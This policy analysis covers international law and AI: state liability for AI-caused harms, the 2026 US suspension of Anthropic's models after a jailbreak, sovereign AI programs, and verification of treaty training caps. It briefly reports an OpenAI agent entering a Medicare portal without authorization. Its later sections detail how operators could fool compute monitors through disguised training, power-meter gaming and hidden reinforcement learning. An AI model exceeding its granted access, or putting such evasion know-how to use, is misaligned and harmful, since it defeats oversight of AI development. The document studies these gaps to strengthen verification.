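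The court might also expect less of state B if it were poor. Suppose it had a small cybercrime unit that needed ten days instead of three. It would then owe $50 million, and the loss for which no state is responsible would rise to $150 million. A standard that depends on capability is fair to state B, but state C would recover less because the attack came from a poor country.

A claim against the company would also be uncertain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The developer in state A is further removed from the harm than the American developer, because a criminal deliberately changed its model.

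| | Medicare portal | Espionage campaign | Open-weight attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | OpenAI by August, Australia in September | China, if Anthropic is right; Anthropic from mid-September | State A may have known what the model could do; state B knew of the attack from day 5 |
| Who could have stopped it | OpenAI; the United States by requiring safeguards; Australia by fixing the portal | China; Anthropic by closing accounts | State A before the release; state B after the warning |
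| Who could pay | OpenAI | China | The developer or state A, and state B only if it is rich enough |
| State most likely responsible | None | China, if the intrusions broke a rule | State B, for the delay |

In the Medicare and open-weight cases, the developer or its state could most easily have prevented the harm and could most easily pay for it, but the developer state probably owes nothing under existing law.

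### Whether states must already regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that existing law obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible. They argue that the principle, combined with the right to life, requires governments to act before anyone has proved the danger.

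If this argument is correct, the United States and China are already in breach whenever they leave frontier training unregulated, and a treaty would only supply the details. The ICJ's climate opinion gives the argument some support because it treated precaution as part of due diligence.

Lawyers still dispute the legal status of the precautionary principle, however, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and the ICJ held in the Pulp Mills case that it did not reverse the burden of proof. The human rights argument is hard to use against the two main developer states. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life, and the United States denies that the covenant applies outside its territory. The right to life also exists in customary law, but a claim on that basis would still have to show that the right extends to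 people in other countries.

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding even for ordinary cyberattacks. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it is, while Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have said they are not convinced. Just Security reasonably calls the duty to take care over AI agents "arguably" part of international law. Most international rules are probably general enough to cover new technology, as another Just Security article argues, but a rule can cover AI without specifying what a government must do about it. The right to life, for example, does not imply a 15-day reporting deadline or a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

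After several heads of AI companies publicly warned of AI's dangers, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. One can share that view without deciding whether a duty already exists.

The United Nations also has 11 norms for state behavior in cyberspace. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, in The Indian Express, recounts that a group of government experts agreed on them in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should also spare critical infrastructure, help when asked and report vulnerabilities responsibly. A permanent UN body now continues this work, but the norms remain non-binding.

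The norm on assistance fits the open-weight attack well, because state C needs state B's help quickly. The norm on territory is less useful. It concerns internationally wrongful acts, which strictly speaking only states can commit, so it may not cover a gang or a company's stray agent. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did report the vulnerability by email, and the norms set no deadline that it missed. They also don't cover training or testing models. The norms provide a common vocabulary for complaints, but they would not have changed the outcome of any of the three cases.

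### What a treaty clause divided by role would add

A treaty could create duties that a state breaches as soon as it fails to act. The commentary in the United Nations collection gives the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to pass a certain law. A party that does not pass it is in breach, and no other party has to show any damage. If a treaty required a reporting rule, Australia could complain that the United States had none, without waiting for an AI agent to cause damage.

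The duties in the next table are a suggestion, and no treaty contains them. The time limits are examples.

| State | Duty | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer state | Make its companies report unauthorized access abroad within 72 hours of discovery, and warn the affected state at once | Australia would have known by about 15 August |
| Deployer state where the user is | Preserve evidence and act within three days of a credible request | State B's deadline would be clear in advance |
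| Host state | Keep records of who rents large numbers of chips, and cut off an attacker on request | Investigators could identify the gang sooner |
| Every state | Staff a contact point for warnings at all hours | OpenAI's email would not have waited for a daily check |

The developer state's duty, unlike most duties in the EU AI Act, must cover training and internal use, because OpenAI had not supplied its agent to anyone when the agent entered the portal. Australia uses plenty of American AI, but its role as a deployer state had nothing to do with the breach. A state that is harmed should therefore have the right to a warning, whether or not it uses the model.

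A general reporting system would also protect more countries than direct arrangements between rivals. The hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 would not have helped Australia. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil build common incident reporting themselves and make access to their markets depend on safety rules. These countries could start without the developer states, but they would learn only what companies chose or had to tell them.

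Under strict reporting rules, a company that expects a lawsuit for each discovery may stop looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it looked through old records. Aviation reduces this problem by keeping accident investigations separate from decisions about blame. An AI treaty could keep incident reports separate in the same way and set heavier penalties for late reporting than for the incident itself, unless the harm was serious.

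Payment would be the hardest part to negotiate. Space law goes furthest in making states pay for private activity. Under a 1972 convention, a state must compensate for damage on the ground caused by objects that it launches or that others launch from its territory, even if it was not at fault. A similar rule for AI would make state A liable for the whole $200 million in the open-weight case. State A would have a strong reason to inspect models before release, but it would probably stay out of the treaty, just as the most likely payers have stayed out of the Basel liability protocol.

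A shared fund might be easier to accept. Tran examines pooled compensation in several fields, including nuclear energy. Under one nuclear convention, in force since 2015, most of each party's contribution to an international fund is based on reactor capacity and a small part on United Nations dues. If an AI fund took nine-tenths of its money in proportion to AI computing power and one-tenth in proportion to UN dues, the United States would pay about 67 percent and China about 11 percent, based on Epoch AI's newest count of chips by country. Counting chips by owner would be fairer to host countries such as Malaysia, which would otherwise pay for American companies' chips.

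Tran questions whether governments should spend public money to insure a private technology that may not produce a public good. Developer states could address this objection by collecting their contributions from AI companies. The fund would pay state C's hospitals for the first eight days of the attack and could then try to recover the rest from state B. The fund could not cover a catastrophe, because the losses might exceed what companies or governments could pay.

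## Sovereign AI programs and states that refuse to be deployers only

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it gave many governments a new reason to want sovereign AI, meaning AI that their own companies or institutes control. A government that wants sovereign AI may refuse to join a treaty that treats it only as a deployer.

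### The suspension of June 2026

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and gave selected organizations access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the order.

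The order was an export control directive. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5* explains that Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

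The US government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon had warned them. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

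Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had requested this, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Winter-Levy describes the restriction as a ban on public release.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June and later ended the restriction on OpenAI. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them. About 100 American organizations had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier, but foreign organizations had to wait.

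The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quoted the European Commission's spokesman as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". French politicians from the far left to the far right called for technological independence. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reported that a senior Indian official promised to raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The head of an Indian cybersecurity firm told Das and Aryan that clients would need weeks instead of hours to fix vulnerabilities. The actual damage may have been smaller, since he sells protection against such risks and older models still worked.

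A safety treaty would sometimes require a developer state to withdraw a model in much the same way, because a government cannot control a dangerous model that it can never withdraw. The weakness of the American order was that it banned only foreigners. That makes sense against foreign spies but not against misuse in general, since a jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Mumbai.

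### Four programs

India, South Korea, the UAE and France have each put public or private money into their own models. The table compares one well-documented model from each program, released between December 2025 and February 2026.

| | India | South Korea | UAE | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $1.25 billion over five years for the government's IndiaAI Mission | 530 billion won (about $380 million) for a model-building contest | $300 million pledged in 2024 for the open-source Falcon models, besides much larger spending on data centers | €1.7 billion that the company Mistral raised in 2025 |
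| Chips | About 38,000 at subsidized prices | About 13,000 in the government's first large purchase | Up to 35,000 GB300s under G42's first license | 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation planned near Paris |
| Model | Sarvam-105B | K-EXAONE, by LG | K2-V2, by a state university | Mistral Large 3 |
| Parameters | 105 billion | 236 billion | 70 billion | 675 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 10.3 billion | 23 billion | 70 billion | 41 billion |
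| Training tokens | 12 trillion | 11 trillion | 12 trillion | Unpublished; 15 trillion assumed here |
| Estimated training compute | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |

The last row uses the European Commission's approximation, six times parameters times tokens. Three of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation counts only those parameters. For K-EXAONE this gives 6 × (23 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12), or about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

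Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, roughly 100 times as much as the Emirati model and 700 times as much as the Indian one. The estimates leave out later training stages, and a lead in compute overstates a lead in ability, because newer algorithms need less compute. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on a common set of tests, gave the Korean model K-EXAONE 32 points in January 2026, when the best American model had about 50. K-EXAONE was clearly behind, but by much less than the 300-fold gap in compute suggests.

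All four models were trained from scratch, although three of the countries have also adapted foreign weights. Sarvam, the Indian start-up, built its main 2025 model on one of Mistral's, then used 4,096 government-supplied H100s to train its own. According to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*, the government has chosen 12 companies to build Indian models, and they had launched four of these models by the time of the suspension. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that the suspension was followed by proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year, 20 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget.

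South Korea has the strictest rule on originality. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and asked them to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model processed images with weights from Qwen, a Chinese model family. The Emirati university had no such rule and built its step-by-step reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen in 2025. It switched to its own model, K2-V2, a few months later.

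France relies on a private company, Mistral. In June 2026 Mistral was reportedly negotiating to raise another €3 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, and the French digital minister pointed to the country's plentiful low-carbon electricity as an advantage. But Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, told readers of The Decoder that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years and that Europe lacked the large data centers to change this.

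None of these models comes near 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of Stauffacher's range for binding rules, but the companies might soon have enough chips to reach it. At the speeds assumed earlier, Mistral's planned 18,000 chips would take about two months, and South Korea's 13,000 a little over three. The companies would have to link the chips into one cluster and use them for nothing else, which is unlikely because customers need them too. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s would take about 19 months. If Reliance builds the data center at Jamnagar as planned, the whole site could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

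### Why a deployer-only class is unattractive

The simplest reason for a state to refuse to be only a deployer is the risk of losing access. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from India's ruling party, said there was "simply no alternative to building sovereign AI capability", according to IANS's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). Former French prime minister Gabriel Attal compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage for much of the world's oil. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, warned AI users to "not confuse access with ownership", in The Indian Express's *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). Kumar's company sells its own model, but his distinction is sound, because nobody could have switched off a model that Indian companies were running on Indian machines.

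Governments also fear that a temporary lead will become a permanent ranking. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reported that Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said Europe must not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control. The NPT makes this fear reasonable. It recognizes only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India could never join as one. An AI treaty that named the United States and China as its developer states would repeat this arrangement with a technology that matters far more to economic growth.

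States also have narrower reasons to develop their own models, such as language and security. India has 22 officially recognized languages, and an American company has little commercial reason to test its safeguards in all of them. An army may want a model that no foreign company can monitor or restrict. Some of these needs do not require a frontier model. A smaller model that a ministry runs on its own computers could transcribe court hearings in Tamil or search military files.

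Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that countries with credible alternatives could get better terms by threatening to change suppliers. This probably works best if the alternative is close in quality. A bank that depends on a frontier model to find vulnerabilities could not credibly threaten to switch to one that scores a third lower on a general test, though a tax office with simpler needs might.

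### Replies from the advocates of adoption

Many people in the same countries think building frontier models is a poor use of money. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wants organizations to use smaller Indian and Chinese open models. He would not ask the government for the tens of billions of dollars that the latest models cost, because "the money has far better uses". Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the Indian technology company Infosys, argues applications could create more value than a race to build the largest model.

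Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos, whatever it invested. He favored securing access through contracts tied to data center investment and backed by credible trade threats. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told a Washington conference that Europe lags partly because American investors will make very large speculative bets, while European projects depend more on public money and cautious lenders (Broadband Breakfast, *Experts Say Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race*, 2026).

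*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defense institute RUSI, recommends faster adoption instead. It argues that for most uses in factories, hospitals and shipping, a model close to the best is good enough if people build it into their work. This argument is convincing for productivity, but much less so for a country facing a cyberattack by someone with the best model, where a small difference in ability may decide whether the defenders find a vulnerability first.

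Adoption also increases dependence unless users can switch to an alternative, such as an open-weight model. But Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that companies may stop publishing weights, so Europe would need several providers of its own. A government could reconcile the two positions by spending most of its money on adoption while still paying for a team able to train, test and repair models.

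### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his two co-authors at Carnegie think the right strategy depends on the speed of frontier progress and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

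In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. One company or a small group develops systems that others cannot copy, and the US government has the ability and the motive to restrict them. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this in the June suspension. He suggests that countries look for a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. South Korea's memory makers already give it such a position.

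The table applies the same two variables to the dispute over sovereign models. The conclusions are not Carnegie's.

| Progress | Gap | Who has the better case |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Critics of dependence are right about the danger, but a national program would probably fall further behind each year. Supply-chain leverage and guaranteed access matter most. |
| Slow | Large | Supporters of building have their best case, because a well-funded joint project has time to catch up. |
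| Fast | Small | Countries do better by adapting open models quickly than by training from scratch, but need skilled staff to keep replacing them. |
| Slow | Small | Advocates of adoption are right. Cheap models do the work, and a cutoff costs little. |

A treaty would itself affect the pace of AI progress and the gap between leading developers and other states. A cap on frontier training would slow progress and might let other states catch up, which would make a deployer-only role less of a disadvantage. If the cap only stopped newcomers, the gap would last as long as the cap did.

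Governments cannot know which scenario they are in, even after the June episode. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, which would mean the gap is small for that task, but the US government acted as though it were large. Winter-Levy recommends keeping options open and considers supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future. That advice favors small national programs over a full attempt to reach the frontier, at least until the size of the gap is clearer.

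### A class that follows conduct

Under a role-based treaty, a state would become a developer state when it first carried out a training run above the threshold, so the treaty would not have to name developer states in advance. India could become a developer state this way, though nothing it does could make it a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

No AI treaty contains rules for moving between roles. A workable set might look like this:

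1. A company tells its government before it starts a run that will cross the threshold, and the government tells the other parties at least 60 days ahead.
2. Before the run begins, the state has a regulator with the power to stop it. A state without enough staff can ask another party or an international body to supervise the run.
3. From the first day, the state owes the same duties as every other developer state, including protection of the weights and a safety file for deployer states.
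4. It keeps those duties while any company there holds the weights of a model above the threshold. If the last one deletes or transfers them, the state leaves the class.

Only the new compute should count when a model is fine-tuned. Otherwise, anyone who adapted a downloaded frontier model would make their country a developer state. The ban on removing safeguards would still apply. Drafters would also have to account for distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, because it could bring a program close to the frontier with a training run far below the threshold. The regulator would therefore need to test unusually capable models as well as count operations.

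Whether these states count as developers then depends on the level and type of threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, none of the four models in the table would have made its country a developer state, and all four governments could continue for some time with only deployment and hosting duties. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the Korean, Emirati and French models would all cross it, and the Indian model would come close.

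If the threshold triggers oversight, classifying states by their conduct answers much of the objection. South Korea could train a larger model by accepting the same audits as the United States. But if the threshold is a ban, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, no state can lawfully cross it. The Korean contest would have to stop short of its 95 percent goal or reach it with less compute. South Korea would then have the same complaint as India about a cap that spares existing models, and the bargain would have to include restrictions on those models or shared access to them.

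### Guaranteed access

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) treats guaranteed access to frontier models as the first step for middle powers, countries with substantial economies that do not lead in AI. It says they can get this access by depending on the United States or China, or by developing their own models. ECFR considers domestic models more secure but probably too expensive for any one country.

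Chatham House, a British research institute, finds that alignment with a superpower is faster and avoids much of the cost. The junior partner becomes vulnerable if relations sour or the superpower's priorities change. A treaty could reduce this risk by putting conditions on a suspension:

- The developer state may suspend a dangerous model at once, but applies the same rule to domestic and foreign users unless it can show that the danger comes from particular users.
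- It gives affected governments written reasons within seven days.
- Where it is safe, the company keeps an earlier model available.
- When access returns in stages, operators of hospitals, power grids and banks qualify by function, wherever they are.

Under these terms, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June. India and France would have had an explanation by 19 June, and their power companies could have regained access to Mythos at the same time as American ones. That would have saved them only a few days in this case, but it could matter a great deal in a six-month suspension.

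A private contract would not have been enough, because the US order in June applied to foreign nationals everywhere and Anthropic had to comply whatever it had promised its customers. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers host secure data centers for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. That would give a company more reason to resist its government, and the government more to lose. But hosting the servers abroad would not by itself have exempted anyone from the order.

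The UAE could use such a guarantee most easily, because it already builds for OpenAI and has investments and military bases to bargain with. South Korea could bargain with its memory chips, although withholding them would hurt its own companies. A guarantee would protect many users in India, and India would give up little for it. Tata Consultancy Services had agreed to buy 50,000 Claude licenses only a week before the suspension. France would probably welcome a guarantee but is unlikely to give up Mistral for one, because French leaders of nearly every party want a domestic supplier. None of the four could rely on the guarantee for military work that the supplier's terms prohibited.

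### Joint projects

If national programs are too small, several countries could build a frontier model together. In an interview with Reed, Leicht put the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, 25 times the fund under discussion in India. If ten countries paid equal shares, each would owe $12.5 billion a year, ten times what India budgeted for its entire five-year mission. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* also makes the case for buying American systems. A country could import models now while paying into a joint project that might take years.

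Supporters often mention Airbus, which European countries created to compete with American aircraft makers, and CERN, the shared physics laboratory near Geneva. Airbus is the closer comparison because it had to sell a product against established rivals, while CERN has no competitor that improves its machine every few months. But an airliner stays competitive for decades, and a frontier model may be outdated within a year. In Chokepoint World, a committee of ten governments could easily take four years to build a model that is three years behind the frontier when it is finished.

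In a project shared by the four programs, France would contribute electricity and a company that has trained large models, South Korea memory chips, the UAE money and data centers, and India engineers and a huge market. The United States could still delay the project by refusing licenses for the processors. The UAE, which has built its AI strategy around American permission, might be the first to withdraw if Washington objected. South Korea might also hesitate because it depends on the United States for its defense.

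For a treaty, the main danger is that a joint project adds another competitor at the frontier. The parties could limit this danger by holding the project to the same oversight as American and Chinese companies, and by making the state where training takes place responsible for stopping an unlawful training run. Every member that received the weights would have to protect them. Members that only used the finished model over the internet would owe deployment duties, even though they had helped pay for it.

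A project that mainly evaluated and adapted existing models would be much cheaper than one that trained its own. It could test safeguards in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and French, keep open-weight models ready in case of a cutoff, and give importing governments a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. India or France could begin such a project with the chips and staff they already have, though it would not give them a frontier model. It would be useful in all four of Carnegie's scenarios, but least useful in Chokepoint World, where the open models would be far behind.

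## Checking a training limit compared with checking deployment duties

A state that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether its rivals have done the same, and some duties are much easier to check than others. An inspector might have to check two obligations in one country. The first is to train nothing above 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. The second is to screen data-center customers, which Gulf hosts have already promised to do, and to stop serious misuse.

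*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors must check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones.

### The first task: a cap on training

The country would first declare the owner and location of each of its AI chips, and any training run that needs approval. The inspector would then visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could begin such visits immediately. Chips that report their own location would make some visits unnecessary, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

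The inspector has to watch a cluster more closely the faster it can reach the cap. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and real training runs achieve less because chips wait for data and for each other. Assume 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, which is about 40 percent of the peak and slightly below the speed assumed earlier. At that speed, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, need about five years.

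| H100s at one site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | The cap as a share of the site's yearly computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | About 500% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 0.08% |

To rule out a banned run at a site with 100,000 chips, the inspector would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of a year's computing. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, a little over 92 percent would be enough.

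Undeclared sites are a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the 10^24 cap within a month and look ordinary from above. A site near the detection threshold, with 10,000 chips, would need nine and a half months to reach 10^26. These detection limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government is hiding sites, the paper cannot rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

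The inspector would therefore rely mainly on chip records. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them.

At a declared site, the inspector would compare what the chips could have done with what the operator says they did. The operator would log the work, and the inspector would repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on separate computers. To check a training run, the inspector would start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat a stretch of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. Re-running 1 percent of the work of a 1,000-chip site would take about ten chips. Those chips would have to be in a data center that both governments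 trusted not to leak models or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Re-running can confirm that the declared work took place, but it cannot show that the chips did nothing else. Because every operation uses energy, a power meter can limit hidden work, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that a meter alone gives only a weak limit. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all three. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

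In the worst case, an inspector using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, which included re-running declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. If the lower figure held for H100s, the inspector of a 1,000-chip site still could not rule out 10^24 hidden operations over six and a half months.

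Network traffic gives the inspector separate evidence. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links out of it. The groups could still serve users but could not train a model together efficiently. Dividing chips this way would work better with a high training cap than a low one, since a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

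A breach of the training cap is easy to define as either a run above the cap or an undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100s. The draft assumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would not need to prove intent. Getting into a suspicious site could be harder. The Executive Council approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions require consensus, so the United States or China seems able to block an inspection of its own data centers. Each country could still use its intelligence agencies for independent checks, which the draft supports.

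### How efficiency gains shrink the cluster

The cluster needed to train a given model shrinks quickly if efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The next table starts from a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 1,000 | 5 years |
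| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 333 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 111 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 37 | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 12 | 3 weeks |

Within four years, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could train a model in three weeks that is as capable as one trained at the cap today. The parties could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, but inspectors would then have many more buildings to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. About 100 H100s can run on 0.1 megawatts.

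If the draft's restrictions on research failed to slow this trend, the inspections would become unworkable within a few years, however good the instruments were. One gap already exists, because 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the draft's lower cap for further training of existing models (10^23 FLOP) in six months.

### Telling training from inference

Many chips at a declared site will be lawfully running models for users. The inspector has to distinguish this use from training, preferably without seeing the model or the users' data.

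Training and inference load a chip differently. A training step passes data forward through the model, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update.

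With an error rate of 3 percent, an inspector who tested 1,000 chips once each would get about 30 wrong answers, though repeated readings would probably correct many of them.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways, each of which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise against detection software that had learned only from the other three. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with short updates to a small set of added weights, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent. A second test, which looked for the dip in power, raised detection of this disguise to at least 98 percent. A government with a large budget could presumably devise disguises that the study did not test.

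Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records the current while the chip does its declared work, and an alarm sounds if the current later looks different. On one H200 running one small model, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

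This method is weak because the operator controls the chip during the first recording. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely, with no warning that it had stopped working. An alarm also shows only that the work is undeclared, so an honest operator would have to record every kind of work it does. That would be very difficult for a cloud company with thousands of customers.

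Both methods need a sensor on individual chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole data center. Chips that train together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall at the same rate. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second was enough to detect this pattern. The method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

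Greatly varying the amount of computing in each step was the only disguise that worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs after a full day. Small experiments suggested that an operator who varied the steps this much would need 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model, so a 29-day run would take at least 56 days. These results are encouraging but rely on simulated power readings. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it.

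The largest gap in this research is probably reinforcement learning, which neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included among the workloads they recorded. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computing.

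A company using reinforcement learning could generate the model's attempts in a data center that seems to be serving users and update the weights somewhere else. If the attempts took 80 percent of the computing, a run of 10^24 FLOP would contain only 2 × 10^23 FLOP of work that looks like training. An inspector who counted only that work would not notice a breach until the whole run exceeded five times the cap. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, so a run over the cap would clearly be illegal, but the inspector might be unable to prove it.

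Slow outside links would not prevent this, because the attempts are mostly text. However, the updated weights have to return to the chips that make the next attempts, and the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Requiring serving sites to register their models and report every change of weights might therefore help inspectors more than another power meter.

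### The second task: screening and misuse

No treaty describes how to inspect screening and misuse, so the following procedure is a suggestion. The government would declare which companies rent out large numbers of chips, how they check customers and how many applicants they refuse. It would also report serious incidents and how quickly the companies and the police responded.

The inspector could compare a random sample of customer files with each customer's payments and chip use. If 1 percent of the files had serious defects, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one defective file. Bank supervisors already check customer records, so the method needs no new technology. But a file can be complete and still describe a shell company whose real owner is unknown.

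Test purchases would show whether the screening works. The inspector would try to rent chips under a false identity, or for a company whose owner should be refused. If the data center wrongly accepted one such applicant in ten, 30 attempts would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the problem. If it accepted one in a hundred, the chance would be only 26 percent. The host government would have to permit these purchases in advance without warning the companies.

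Incident reports are harder to check, because a company that doesn't look for misuse has nothing to report. The inspector could compare the company's reports with complaints from victims and warnings from other governments. If those sources described attacks the company hadn't reported, the inspector could ask for its records from that period.

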